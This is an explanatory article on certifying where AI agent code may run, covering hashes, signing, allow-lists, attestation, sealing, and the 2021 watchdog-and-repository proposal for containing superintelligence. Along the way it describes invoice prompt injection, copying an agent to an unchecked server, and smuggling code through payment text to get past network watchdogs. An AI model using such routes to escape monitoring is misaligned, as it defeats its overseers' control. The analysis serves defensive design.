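# Certifying where AI agent code may run: software identifiers, code signing, trusted repositories and attestation

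## What is certified, and who checks it

Certification of AI agent code uses computer-security mechanisms to give the software behind an AI agent an identity that a machine can check. An AI agent is a system built around an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by calling tools, running code and reading documents. Certification aims to ensure that the agent runs only in approved environments and that its code goes only to approved places. Most of the mechanisms are older than agents. Vendors already sign firmware, device drivers and phone apps, for example. Researchers, companies and standards bodies have begun to apply these mechanisms to agents. Their schemes include a 2021 proposal for "imprinted" software identifiers, marketplaces for agent skills, and designs for AI chips that block uncertified workloads.

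### The parts of an agent

For certification, agent code must be defined broadly, as everything that determines what an agent does. It includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the program that runs the model, the tools the agent can call, its instructions, its skills and any code the agent writes for itself. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, scripts and files that an agent loads to gain an ability.

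Only some of these are programs in the ordinary sense. The runtime, which is the program that runs the model, consists of instructions for a processor, and so do most tools. The weights are a very large table of numbers, which the runtime reads much as a word processor reads a document. The agent's instructions and most of a skill are plain text, which the runtime passes to the model. Scripts are programs stored as text, which another program must read and carry out. Operating systems developed their checks mainly for programs, but much of what makes one agent different from another is in files that those checks treat as data.

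A company might use an agent to handle invoices. The agent has a weights file, a runtime and one skill, which explains in prose how to match an invoice to a purchase order and which account to charge. When an invoice arrives in an unfamiliar format, the agent writes a short Python script to extract the totals. The company's IT department approved the weights, the runtime and the skill, but not the script, which did not exist at the time.

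Even the approved parts do not share a single identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identity of a model, which a hash of its weights can express, from that of a configured agent, which also depends on its instructions and tool permissions. A company that checks only the weights therefore learns nothing about the skill. A running process also has its own identity, usually a short-lived certificate tied to one host. A thousand copies of the invoice agent could run at once with the same weights and instructions, and only the process certificates would distinguish them. Permissions that a person or an organisation has delegated to the agent are separate from all of these identities.

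### Hashes, signatures and approved lists

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a US government standard, specifies several hash functions, including SHA-256. SHA-256 turns a file of almost any length, whether a ten-line script or several hundred gigabytes of model weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a file to fit a given hash or find two files with the same hash. A hash can therefore serve as a software identifier, a value that names one exact piece of software. Nobody can tell from the hash alone who made the software or whether it is safe.

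Code signing adds the signer's identity. The signer uses a secret signing key to produce a signature over the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) divides the work among a developer who submits the code, a signer who confirms the developer's authority and signs, and a verifier on the receiving side. The verifier is software, often part of the operating system, that uses a few stored certificates, called trust anchors, to determine whose signatures to accept. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since signing and identifies who controlled it at that time. The signer may not have read the code carefully, however, and anyone who steals the signing key can produce equally valid signatures.

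Under allow-listing, a machine runs only software on an approved list, which can identify software by its hash or signature. Antivirus software instead blocks what it recognises as bad and lets the rest run. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), which uses the older name for the practice, compares the attributes that such a list can use. A file's name or location is weak evidence, since an attacker can put a malicious file in the right folder under a familiar name. A hash is exact, but every update produces a new one. The machine may refuse a legitimate update if nobody adds the new hash, and it will keep accepting a version with known flaws until someone removes the old one. A list of trusted publishers needs less upkeep but is less strict. If the company accepts any skill that a certain vendor has signed, it also accepts last year's faulty version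 of the invoice skill.

Provenance is a verifiable record of where software came from and how it was built, which neither a hash nor a signature records. Under SLSA, a specification for software supply chain security, provenance should be detailed enough for a recipient to check the build against expectations and for others to repeat it. SLSA grades builds in levels, each with stronger guarantees against tampering than the last. A repository, a store from which machines fetch software, can keep provenance records and vouch for what it holds. For model weights, the closest existing document is the model card, which describes training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka and colleagues observe that a model card is only a disclosure, with no cryptographic link to the weights a company actually deploys.

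Attestation is a machine's signed statement about which software it has loaded, which lets others check the machine from a distance. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet's main standards body, the IETF, describes three roles. An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises the evidence against a policy, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to deal with the attester. In one of the IETF's examples, a healthcare system refuses to send patient records to a computer not known to be in a good state. SLSA uses the word more loosely, for any authenticated statement about a piece of software, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* extends it to assurances about a model's fairness or performance. A statement of either of these looser kinds can be genuine without establishing what a distant machine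 is running.

Sealing means encrypting code or data so that only a specified environment can decrypt it. The hardware, or a separate server that holds the key, releases it only if the environment matches the specification. That environment is often a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can attest to what it runs. In RAND's description, a TEE encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them.

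### Changing one byte

Suppose someone replaces a single byte in each part of the invoice agent on a company server that uses allow-listing. The altered files keep their names, locations and sizes, so a list based on those attributes would still accept them. Their hashes no longer match, but what happens next depends on which program computes the hash and when.

The runtime is the simplest case because the operating system checks programs as they start. Integrity Policy Enforcement is one Linux component that does this. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* page, it compares executable code with an approved hash or signature and denies execution when the code does not match, so an altered runtime does not start.

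The weights are different because the operating system does not execute them. Sedgewick and colleagues' 2015 list of other files that some allow-listing products monitor includes libraries, scripts, macros and configuration files, but not model weights. The reliable place to check the weights is the runtime, which can hash them before loading and stop if the hash does not match the expected value. If the runtime's developers left out this step, the runtime loads the altered model. A one-byte change might have no visible effect on the model's answers, or it might corrupt an important weight. The hash changes in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

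A machine usually checks a skill at installation, by verifying the signature on the package that contains it. According to the Linux documentation, most packages are now signed, but the files inside them usually are not. If the skill changes after the machine unpacks it, the change will therefore go undetected unless the runtime checks the skill again each time it loads it.

The script has no approved version, so there is no hash to compare it with. Under a strict list, the original script fails the same way as the altered one.

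A failed check does not always stop a program from running. Most allow-listing products have an audit mode, which Sedgewick and colleagues recommend for trials, in which the machine logs unlisted programs but still runs them. The Linux component has an equivalent setting. A company can therefore truthfully say that it has allow-listing on its servers even if the servers block nothing. Products also have different criteria for approval. Smart App Control, a Windows feature, blocks untrusted or unsigned applications, but Microsoft also uses an AI service to predict whether a program is safe. That prediction about likely behaviour is much less definite than a match between two hashes.

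The Linux documentation recommends its strict-checking component for fixed-purpose devices whose owner supplies all the software, such as a network firewall in a data centre. It describes use on general-purpose computers as a long way off. A server that runs only the invoice agent comes close to a fixed-purpose device, except that the agent keeps writing new scripts.

### Copying the agent to another machine

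If the whole agent is copied unchanged to a rented server that has no allow-list, its hashes still match the approved values and its signatures are still valid. But nothing on the server checks them, so the agent runs there, as the altered agent would have.

A signature protects a machine's owner from unwanted code if the machine checks signatures. It can't stop the code from running on machines where the code's owner doesn't want it, because their operators can ignore the signature. Otsuka and colleagues make the related point that anyone who has a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can enforce a limit of one instance without some binding to hardware.

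Sealing supplies such a binding by limiting where the code can be used at all. If the vendor had encrypted the weights under a key that only the company's own server can obtain, the copy on the rented server would be unreadable, and the runtime there could not load it even if the operator wanted it to. Allow-listing, by contrast, needs the cooperation of whoever runs the destination machine.

Sealing protects only what the vendor encrypted, and an unencrypted copy of the weights anywhere else defeats it. A thief might do without the company's runtime and skill, since the other parts of an agent are often easier to replace than the weights. The weights also have to be in usable form while the model runs, and their secrecy then depends on how well the approved environment keeps out other programs and the machine's administrator. The rented server's operator cannot use this agent but can still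 run another, because sealing doesn't restrict what else the server may run.

Neither of these mechanisms controls where code is sent. That is a third task, usually called egress control, which limits what may leave an environment and to which destinations. The allow-list on the company's server could not stop the copy from travelling over a network to the rented server, because the list restricts which files may be executed, not which may be sent. Sedgewick and colleagues place lists for network traffic outside the scope of their guide. A firewall might let the invoice agent's server connect only to the payment system and the supplier database. Such a rule matters more when the agent's own tools include file access and a network connection, since the agent could then make the copy itself.

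Egress control works at the sending end, before a copy exists elsewhere. If it fails, sealing can still make the copy useless. With a plain list of approved destinations, an approved recipient may still pass the file on. Attestation can strengthen the rule somewhat by letting the sender require evidence about the software on the receiving machine before transmitting anything, as in the IETF's healthcare example. This helps only with transfers whose sender requires that evidence.

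### Approved programs and unapproved instructions

The agent's Python script raises a problem that sealing and egress control do not address. Python is an interpreter, a program that reads instructions as text and carries them out. When the agent runs its script, the operating system starts Python, which is on the approved list, and Python then opens the script as a file. According to the Linux documentation, scripts run this way are "merely text files" to the integrity component, which checks them only if the interpreter requests it.

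Linux now lets an interpreter check whether the kernel, the core of the operating system, would allow a given file to run directly, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* page. One setting makes cooperating interpreters refuse files that fail this check. Another makes them refuse commands that don't come from a file, such as those a user types in. With both settings off, which is the default, interpreters run every script and command. Neither setting affects an interpreter whose developers haven't added the check.

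Windows has a similar arrangement with a similar gap. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* describes how cooperating interpreters check scripts against the policy. PowerShell, Microsoft's own scripting tool, does this and runs unapproved scripts only in a restricted mode. Many Python and Java engines from other suppliers do not check the policy, so a company that allows one of these engines implicitly allows every script that engine runs.

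This leaves the company with three awkward choices. It can block Python, but then the agent loses its way of dealing with unfamiliar invoices. It can allow Python and accept whatever the agent writes. Or it can require approval for each script, so that a person or another program must review code that the agent wrote seconds earlier and is waiting to run. To simplify ordinary updates, many allow-listing products let an administrator name certain programs as trusted updaters, and any file they create goes onto the list automatically. If the agent had that status, its scripts would go onto the list without review. The Linux component also cannot verify code that a program generates directly in memory, because that code never becomes a file.

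The Linux documentation mentions a different approach in connection with web browsers. A browser regularly runs scripts from strangers, and its JavaScript engine does not need permission for each one because the browser should already confine them so that they cannot harm the user's machine. Similarly, the invoice agent's script could run with access only to the invoice in question. This is probably more workable than reviewing every script, but it relies on limiting the script's effects instead of certifying its identity.

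The model is also an interpreter, in a looser sense, and is harder to police. The runtime passes it the company's instructions, the skill and the text of each invoice, and the agent acts on the model's response. Suppose an invoice contains small print telling the reader to send payment to a new account. If the agent complies, it has carried out an instruction that nobody at the company approved, even though the weights, runtime and skill still match their hashes. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, attribute the exposure to the way agents take in documents, emails, databases and web pages. Otsuka and colleagues, in discussing agent identity, likewise point out that an attacker can inject a prompt, steal credentials or abuse an agent's tools without changing the underlying model.

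Python scripts can be checked at a definite point, when the interpreter opens them. The model, however, receives both the skill and the invoice as text, and no separate step marks one passage as an instruction and another as information. A list of approved documents would not help either, because invoices are new and come from outsiders, and an agent that read only those already approved would be of little use.

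An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. The same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so Otsuka and colleagues argue that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that each step in a sequence may be authorised without anyone having considered the combined result. The invoice agent, for example, may have permission to edit supplier records and to schedule payments, which together let it redirect money.

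A verified identity is still useful. If a tester has examined the invoice agent and recorded its hashes, a later match shows that the company is running the same weights, runtime and skill, so the test results still apply, within their original limits. But a match cannot remove a fault that was present at signing. The Linux documentation explicitly excludes malicious but authorised developers from the threats that its component addresses. Similarly, a model that acquired a flaw in training will pass every hash and signature check as long as nobody changes it.

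## The 2021 proposal for imprinted software IDs and a global repository

The invoice agent's Python script had no approved version, so a strict allow-list had to refuse it. In November 2021, Erland Wittkotter and Roman Yampolskiy posted a proposal for giving AI-written programs an approved version, which they revised in February 2022. Wittkotter is a physicist and inventor, and Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who has questioned whether people can control advanced AI. Under their rules, a program that an AI system writes may not run until a global repository has stored and certified it. The certified program then carries an "imprinted Software ID", which should make it unusable outside one dedicated part of a computer.

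The 2021 proposal deals with artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI system much smarter than people, and assumes that it would find every weak spot in a computer. Its main demand is that people must be able to shut such a system down and erase it from every device. Certification supports that demand in two ways. If the programs the AI writes are in the repository and work without it, people can switch off the AI and keep the programs. And if all of its programs have to be in the repository, finding one that isn't there reveals the AI's activity.

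The repository holds the code the AI writes, while the AI itself would be kept separately in protected stores called ASI Shelters, which the authors expect countries to run.

### From the repository to the processor

The invoice agent would follow roughly these steps. It writes its script inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. Each device has one virtual machine for AI-written code, which Wittkotter and Yampolskiy call the ASI Software Environment. The agent then submits the script to the repository, which stores it, signs it, makes it searchable and presumably adds the Software ID. If the agent later changes a line, it must submit the result as a new script.

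When a device fetches the certified script, the executable watchdog checks it first. The watchdog is a small separate computer that sits between the storage drive and the main processor and controls all access to the drive by that processor. It computes the hash of every executable file, including scripts and configuration files, and compares it with a list from a server, part of which it stores on the device. For AI-written code, it also confirms that the repository has certified the file. It keeps files with unknown hashes off the drive. If one is already there, the watchdog interrupts its transfer into memory before the processor can run it. An attempt to save an unregistered script counts as a rule violation, which the watchdog reports to an outside server without the AI's knowledge.

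If the hash matches, the script passes into the virtual machine, where a second device, the processor watchdog, removes the imprinted data before the script runs. The watchdog can also freeze the main processor for a millisecond, without warning, and search its memory for altered programs and for signs that a program has secretly used the network, drive, camera or microphone.

On Linux and Windows, the software that enforces an allow-list shares a processor and memory with the programs it restricts, so an attacker who takes over the operating system also takes over the check. The proposal's watchdogs have their own processors and software, which the main processor cannot read or change. They keep instructions and data on physically separate paths, so they cannot run anything the main processor sends them as an instruction. This separation is probably the soundest idea in the proposal. The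 executable watchdog also closes part of the approved-interpreter gap, because it hashes a script as the script leaves the drive, whether or not Python requests a check. But a command that the agent passes to Python without saving it does not cross the drive. Only the processor watchdog could catch such a command, and the proposal does not explain how it would tell a new command from ordinary data in memory.

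Review by a person would delay the invoice, but the proposal leaves room for a much faster process. It requires the repository to store AI-written code but describes validation as optional, so "certified" could mean only that the code is on record. Under the proposal, people could also examine stored programs later without telling the AI. If the script had sent money to the wrong account, investigators would have an exact copy of it, but their review would come too late to stop the payment.

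### Refusing everything unknown

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose that a protected device treat all unknown code outside the virtual machine as malware, without analysis or evidence. They argue that a superintelligence could regularly change its appearance and hide like a rootkit, which is malware that alters the operating system to conceal itself.

There is also an older, theoretical reason, which they do not cite. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can examine all other programs and correctly identify which are viruses, meaning programs that infect other programs. He started by supposing that a perfect detector exists. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, infects nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus, and infects other programs if the detector classifies it as a non-virus. The detector would be wrong in both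 cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

Detecting viruses by what programs do, rather than by reading their code, does not avoid the problem. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, normally modifies other programs. By Cohen's definition, a compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus, although a legitimate one. To distinguish precisely between legitimate and illegitimate behaviour, a detector would again have to judge the compiler's input by its appearance.

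The proof rules out only a detector that is right about every program. A detector can still be written for any particular virus. In one of Cohen's examples, the computer refuses to run any file whose first line is 1234567, and the attacker responds by changing the line to 123456. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) warns against reading "impossible" as "hopeless", since defenders can aim for methods that work well in practice. Antivirus companies sell products that use such methods. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want something stricter because they expect an opponent who would learn how each detector works and write code to evade it.

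An allow-list avoids the problem in Cohen's result because a computer can quickly check whether a program's hash is on a list without having to work out what the program would do. However, it also blocks many harmless programs. Cohen considered a milder version of this tradeoff when he suggested that defenders might accept many false alarms, and even miss some viruses, to catch a large number of them.

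Someone still has to decide what goes on the list, and Cohen's proof means that no method can sort every submission correctly. The proof does allow reviewers to reject any program they are unsure about and accept only those simple enough to analyse. A ten-line script that reads one invoice and prints a total may well qualify, but a large program from a system much smarter than the reviewers probably would not. The proposal does not describe what a reviewer should look for.

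### What the imprint might be

The steps so far depend on hashes and would work without an imprint. The 2021 proposal describes the imprint in only one sentence, in its account of the processor watchdog, and the revision leaves that sentence unchanged. According to that sentence, certified code contains, through its Software ID, data that allow it to run only in the dedicated virtual machine, because the processor watchdog removes these data. The proposal doesn't specify the format of the data or who inserts them.

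Any fuller account is therefore a reconstruction, but the repository most likely inserts extra bytes among the program's instructions. For example, if a program consists of instructions A, B, C and D, the repository might put the ID between B and C. An ordinary processor runs A and B, then fails when it tries to run the ID as an instruction. In the virtual machine, the watchdog removes the ID first, so the processor receives A, B, C and D. A Python script would behave in much the same way, because Python would stop at text it could not parse.

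This would explain why the proposal includes an imprint as well as a hash. Once the repository has certified the script, the executable watchdog accepts it. Without the imprint, the main operating system could then run this AI-written script alongside the owner's programs, which the proposal is meant to prevent. The imprint would make the script fail on that operating system.

The reconstruction also raises a problem with the hashes, which differ because the file on the drive contains the ID and the code in memory does not. To find altered programs in memory, the processor watchdog would need a second approved hash for the version without the ID. The repository could easily supply one, but the paper does not mention this.

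Someone else could easily remove the imprint. Every protected device would contain a watchdog that removes it, so every manufacturer would have to know the format. Anyone else who learned the format could delete the same bytes with an ordinary editing program.

The AI that wrote the script would not even need to do that, because it had the script before the repository added anything and may have kept a copy. A protected device would refuse that copy because its hash is not on the list, but a device without watchdogs would run it. The imprint could therefore keep certified code out of the wrong part of a protected machine, and it might stop careless copying to other machines. It would not stop a determined opponent from running the code elsewhere, and that is the only kind of opponent the proposal addresses.

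A stronger imprint would use a secret. If the repository encrypted part of the program and only the watchdogs had the key, a person who knew the format still couldn't remove the imprint. This would be a form of sealing, though the AI would still have its own original copy, without the imprint. The 2021 proposal describes hardware that could hold such keys, so something like this may be what was meant, but the proposal doesn't say so.

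### Keys made from the surroundings

More than twenty years earlier, *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents* (Riordan and Schneier, 1998) showed how to tie code to an environment without special hardware. The paper dealt with mobile agents, which are programs that move from computer to computer across a network. An agent might search a patent database to check whether an idea was new, but the owner of each computer it visited could read the whole program, including the idea. Riordan and Schneier wanted a program that would stay unreadable until it reached the right place and would not reveal beforehand which place that was.

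In their construction, N is a value that the program can find only in the right environment, such as the name of a machine on a company's internal network. H is a hash function. The programmer computes

K = H(N)

and uses K as the key to encrypt the program's instructions. The programmer then hashes the result again,

M = H(H(N)),

and puts M into the program together with the encrypted instructions. Wherever the program arrives, it collects the values it can find, hashes each one twice and compares the results with M. If one matches, the single hash of that value is the key.

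The second hash is necessary because without it, M would equal the key, H(N), and anyone could read the key in the program. With M = H(H(N)), an attacker would have to invert the hash function to get the key from M, which is infeasible. Riordan and Schneier also give a version in which the program contains H(N) and the key is N itself. It is secure for the same reason, as long as N is hard to guess.

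As an example with small numbers, let the "hash" of a number be the last three digits of its square, and let the company's server have the value N = 127.

- The square of 127 is 16,129, so the key K is 129.
- The square of 129 is 16,641, so the check value M is 641.
- The secret is the account number 350. The programmer encrypts it by adding the key, which gives 479.

The program carries only 641 and 479. On a machine with the value 212, the first hash is 944 and the second is 136. Because 136 does not match 641, the program recovers nothing. On the company's server, the hashes are 129 and 641. The second hash matches, so the program subtracts the first, 129, from 479 to recover 350.

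An attacker could quickly defeat this toy hash by trying all thousand three-digit values. A real hash function has the same weakness if N comes from a short list of likely values, because an attacker can hash every entry on the list, which is called a dictionary attack. Riordan and Schneier make this harder by deriving the key from several values, for example the names of three machines behind the same firewall. If there are 200 machines inside, the program has to try at most 8 million ordered combinations, which takes a fraction of a second at a billion hashes per second. An outsider who has to consider a billion possible names faces 10²⁷ combinations, which would take about 30 billion years at that speed, though much less if the outsider can guess how the company names its machines.

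Riordan and Schneier also describe keys that expire. The programmer sends a server an expiry date and a random number. If the date is still in the future, the server hashes both with its own secret and returns the result, which the programmer uses as the encryption key. Later the program sends the same date and number, and the server returns the key only if the date has not passed. A repository could use this to retire old versions of certified code, such as last year's faulty invoice skill. The server does not need information about what the code is for. Riordan and Schneier name the scheme's main weakness as the risk that whoever runs the server could conspire with an attacker. Anyone who decrypted the skill before it expired could also keep a readable copy.

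Environmental keys have a clear advantage over the imprint because the code is encrypted, so knowing the format does not help anyone who lacks the value. But Riordan and Schneier state that an attacker who has both the program and the right environment learns everything. They regard this as often acceptable, because their purpose was to hide the program from the computers it passed through. The limit is more serious with an AI agent, which is already in the right environment when it works on the company's server. The agent can read the machine's name as easily as the program can, and it can take the name along with the code. To protect code from other software on the same machine, the key has to come from something that software cannot read.

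Riordan and Schneier also point out that a virus could use their method to carry instructions that nobody could read outside its target. A repository would therefore have to be suspicious of encrypted sections, because a reviewer cannot assess anything that stays unreadable until the program reaches some unknown machine.

### Keeping modified code at home

The processor watchdog also performs a form of egress control. If the AI modifies a certified program, the watchdog checks whether the repository has received and certified the new version. It can also prevent the AI's tools from sending modified code or data to any server except the repository. An AI could therefore keep improving its programs, but it would have to submit each improvement to the repository before another machine could get it.

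To enforce this rule, the watchdog must recognise modified code among everything else that leaves the machine. A list of hashes is of little use because the modified code has an unknown hash, as does every e-mail and spreadsheet the company sends. Compressing or encrypting the code would change its bytes again.

The proposal therefore adds a network watchdog to the networking hardware. Software makers voluntarily disclose the format of the data their programs send and receive, and the watchdog compares traffic with these certified patterns. It can block or report anything that deviates, and it checks at random so the AI cannot learn when it is being watched. A content watchdog applies a similar rule to stored files. The AI must use its own file formats and network channels, and hiding its data in formats that people use is a violation. This separation would at least give people a smaller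 and more clearly marked stream of data to inspect.

A system like this has a good chance of detecting several hundred gigabytes of model weights being sent out, but much less chance of detecting a short program. The invoice agent, for instance, is allowed to send payments, and a payment usually includes a line of free text. If the program were split across many payments, with a few characters of code in each line, the payments would still match the certified pattern exactly.

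Wittkotter and Yampolskiy accept that any tool for detecting violations will probably miss some and raise false alarms. They rely on deterrence to compensate for these errors. The AI would not know which checks were active, and people would offer it a pardon if it confessed every violation. If it left out one for which they had evidence, they could terminate it. This assumes that the AI responds to threats, and Wittkotter and Yampolskiy concede that no software has yet developed an understanding of deterrence on its own.

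### Key-safes

All the watchdogs depend on servers to send them the lists of approved hashes, the certified patterns and the updates. An attacker who could forge these messages could add a malicious program to the approved list, and the watchdogs would then let it through on every device. Cryptographic keys normally prevent such forgeries, but the authors assume that a superintelligence could steal any key that passes through the main processor.

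The proposed solution is the key-safe, a hardware store that keys never leave in readable form. Separate units next to it do all the encryption and decryption. The first keys are installed during manufacture, through a process that auditors can check.

The key-safes keep even public keys secret, to exclude imitations. This is unusual, because public keys can normally be published without harm and are useful largely for that reason. A device refers to a public key only by its hash and obtains the key itself, in encrypted form, from a special directory that answers only genuine key-safes. A program imitating a key-safe therefore never gets the keys it would need to take part. The design is deliberately incompatible with the certificates and protocols that now secure websites, although, according to the proposal, small changes to those protocols should be enough.

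Important services would also have many equivalent secret keys instead of one. Each device would know only a few of them, so a device that used any other key would reveal that someone had tampered with it. The paper acknowledges that an intruder who listened to messages without changing them could still escape notice.

A key-safe makes a key hard to steal, but an attacker may be able to use the key without extracting it. A critic made this point in an open response to the companion paper, in which Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose a worldwide "kill switch" for superintelligence. The critic observes that encryption protects a message only between the place where it is encrypted and the place where it is decrypted. An attacker could deceive the person who types the message, or steal the device and have its key-safe decrypt whatever they liked. The same objection applies to certification. A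 valid signature from the repository's key-safe would identify the hardware that made it, but an impostor might have requested it.

Wittkotter partly met this objection in a later forum post, which does not mention the critic. He notes that when a device has a single security component, nothing else on the device can detect its misuse. He would therefore install several components, each with its own operating system, to monitor one another. He would also keep people out of low-level security entirely, because attackers can deceive or blackmail them. Several components would make secret misuse harder on a device in normal use, but they would do less against a thief with the tools to separate one from the others. Automation also cannot take over every decision, since people would presumably still set the rules for what the repository certifies.

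### Every device in every country

The scheme's value depends on how many machines have watchdogs. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want every country to require the kill switch in new devices, and they suggest building it into the other watchdogs. For older equipment, they propose add-on cables or connectors. They admit that old devices and storage media are a problem and that detecting a superintelligence on an unprepared device is most likely impossible. In an extreme emergency, the law would have to allow the destruction of every device that lacked the switch.

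The critic considers the proposal hopeless, arguing that a civilisation that could coordinate so well would not have released a dangerous AI. That goes a little too far, because hardware can also spread without such coordination. The authors expect the watchdogs to pay for themselves through better protection against ordinary malware, and if they are right, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to install them. However, partial coverage is much less useful against a dangerous AI than against malware. A company that protects nine of its ten servers has probably prevented most infections, but an AI could still run uncertified code on the tenth.

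The critic also lists places where data could survive a global erasure, including printed pages, human memory and a small, forgotten computer that a farmer once set up in a field to count sheep. These examples weaken the kill switch, which has to reach every copy, more than they weaken certification. A printed program does nothing until someone enters it into a machine that will run it, and a sheep counter can run only very small programs. The more serious gap in certification is the stock of old servers and graphics processors that are powerful enough for useful AI work. The critic's point about size applies fully to both the kill switch and certification. If the key ideas behind an AI system fit on a postcard, as the critic suggests they might, neither a network filter nor a rule about file formats is likely to contain them.

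The authors say little about who would run the repository. They recognise that an AI could gain control of a government, and that technical measures can achieve only so much if the political system is compromised. In a global repository, one dishonest or deceived certifier could admit a program to every protected device, whereas today a corrupt software vendor reaches only its own customers. The authors also warn that an AI helping to design the watchdogs' processors could leave backdoors in them, and they recommend open designs that many experts can inspect. Such inspection can reveal flaws in a design, but it cannot establish that a factory built a particular chip to match it.

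Honest certifiers could also use tools that have been tampered with. In 1984 Cohen described a compiler altered to detect when it is compiling a system's login program and add a backdoor. It also detects new versions of the compiler and alters them in the same way. A reviewer who read only the login program's source code would find nothing wrong. If the repository then compiled the program with this tool, it would certify the version with the backdoor, and every later hash check would succeed.

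Wittkotter acknowledges this danger in later forum comments about "Hacker-AI", which is narrower than a superintelligence and finds flaws in software, steals keys and hides from detection. He calls it a "huge problem" if such a system is already on developers' machines, because it could sabotage the security software through hidden backdoors or weak compilation tools. He has no finished solution, but suggests earning experts' trust through open source code and constant scrutiny of both the code and the tools. This may work if the scrutiny starts early enough. However, the critic expects a superintelligence to stay hidden until human knowledge of it is no longer much of a threat. In that case, reviewers might be relying on sabotaged tools without any reason to suspect them.

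Wittkotter's later post also loosens the approved list. A device would accept both software registered by its maker and "graylisted" files, whose hashes have been statistically identified as part of a known publication. This would make it much easier to cover old software whose makers have disappeared, but it would also admit files that nobody had vouched for because many computers already had them. He also argues that flaws in approved software would no longer matter, because a device would detect or reject any code that exploited them. This is true only of attacks that need new code, so it does not cover prompt injection.

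Wittkotter and Yampolskiy report no prototype and no test of the system. Wittkotter alone published the key-safe design at a 2021 workshop on hardware security, but they cite their joint papers on the executable watchdog and the kill switch as unpublished. Nobody has measured how much the watchdogs would slow a computer or how often the network patterns would flag legitimate traffic. A company could try the least speculative part with its own repository, which would have to certify each of the invoice agent's scripts before the server ran it. The company wouldn't need an imprint or an international agreement, but it would still have to review scripts about as fast as the agent wrote them.

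## Certified module repositories and checks before installation

Even if a company reviewed every script its invoice agent wrote, most of the code the agent ran would come from strangers. A ten-line script that reads a PDF invoice usually relies on a much larger library, called a dependency, that someone else wrote and published in a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Agents now choose, download and install dependencies themselves, often before anyone has looked at them.

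Two designs from 2026 check code at opposite ends of the download. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes that people certify modules in the repository and that agents use only those modules. *ZitPit* (Taylor, Brousseau and colleagues, 2026) leaves public repositories unchanged and checks each download as it reaches the company's machines.

### Certification at the store

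In Enyedi's design, a module is a reusable component with declared inputs and outputs, and a team certifies each one in four stages. Automated checks first confirm that the module's provenance is complete, that others can reproduce its build and that its dependencies are acceptable. Human auditors then read the sensitive code and consider how someone might abuse it. Next, the team runs the module under typical settings in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Finally, the team assigns an assurance level and publishes the module. Lower levels require sound engineering and provenance, and higher levels also require formal analysis, which is mathematical reasoning about what the code can do.

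A certified PDF library would carry a record with these parts:

- a provenance statement, which names the builder, the build process and the dependencies;
- an interface contract, which defines valid inputs and outputs and any conditions that must always hold;
- security attributes, such as the permissions the library needs;
- its assurance level;
- a hash that covers all its dependencies, including the dependencies of its dependencies.

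Enyedi wants human review because malicious code can have genuine provenance and signatures. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, a contributor spent years winning a maintainer's trust and then hid a backdoor in a compression library that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend on. Enyedi would therefore require several reviewers for each module. He also expects sandbox tests to catch such a backdoor, which seems optimistic. The XZ backdoor acted inside a separate remote-login program, so testing the compression library alone might have revealed nothing unusual. A reviewer who studied the build scripts would have had a better chance of finding the backdoor.

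Enyedi says less about how to confine an agent to certified modules. Agents may select modules only from the catalogue, and their prompts include the interface contracts. But an agent can ignore its prompt, and Enyedi's list of open problems includes guardrails that make AI systems choose certified modules.

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a stricter mechanism built for a different purpose. It uses a hook, a program that the agent's runtime calls at a fixed point and that the model cannot skip. When the agent tries to write a dependency into a project's list, the hook looks it up in the public registry and blocks the write if the package does not exist or the version is out of date. A similar hook could check a certified catalogue instead. It would have to recognise every way of declaring a dependency. YUL missed two outdated dependencies because they were in a part of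 the file that it did not read. Enyedi's build system, which verifies the provenance of the finished program, could serve as a second barrier.

Enyedi does not describe how to withdraw a certificate, and he leaves retiring old modules and settling disputes to future research. The simplest procedure would be to delete the module from the catalogue. New projects could then no longer select it, but existing programs would keep their copies, and the signatures on those copies would still verify. *Trusted Distribution and Authentication of AI Agent Artifacts* (M M, 2026) proposes that the consuming machine check a component's current status before downloading or running it, so that a publisher's recall would reach the whole ecosystem. This would also cover installed copies if their machines repeat the check each time they start the program.

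### One request through ZitPit

ZitPit is an open-source program from the VEOX Research Group. Its main rule is that software the company has not seen before may not run on a protected machine until a policy decision permits it. The rule applies to each exact version, so a new release of a familiar library counts as unseen.

Suppose the invoice agent requests the latest version of a library called pdf-totals from a public Git repository (Git is a widely used system for storing versions of code). ZitPit intercepts the request and identifies the exact version, because "latest" could refer to different code tomorrow. It then checks the available provenance against the company's policy and writes a record, which Taylor and colleagues call a policy event. The record contains the original request, the exact version, the provenance result, the verdict, a pointer to the evidence, the context, and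 details of expiry or revocation.

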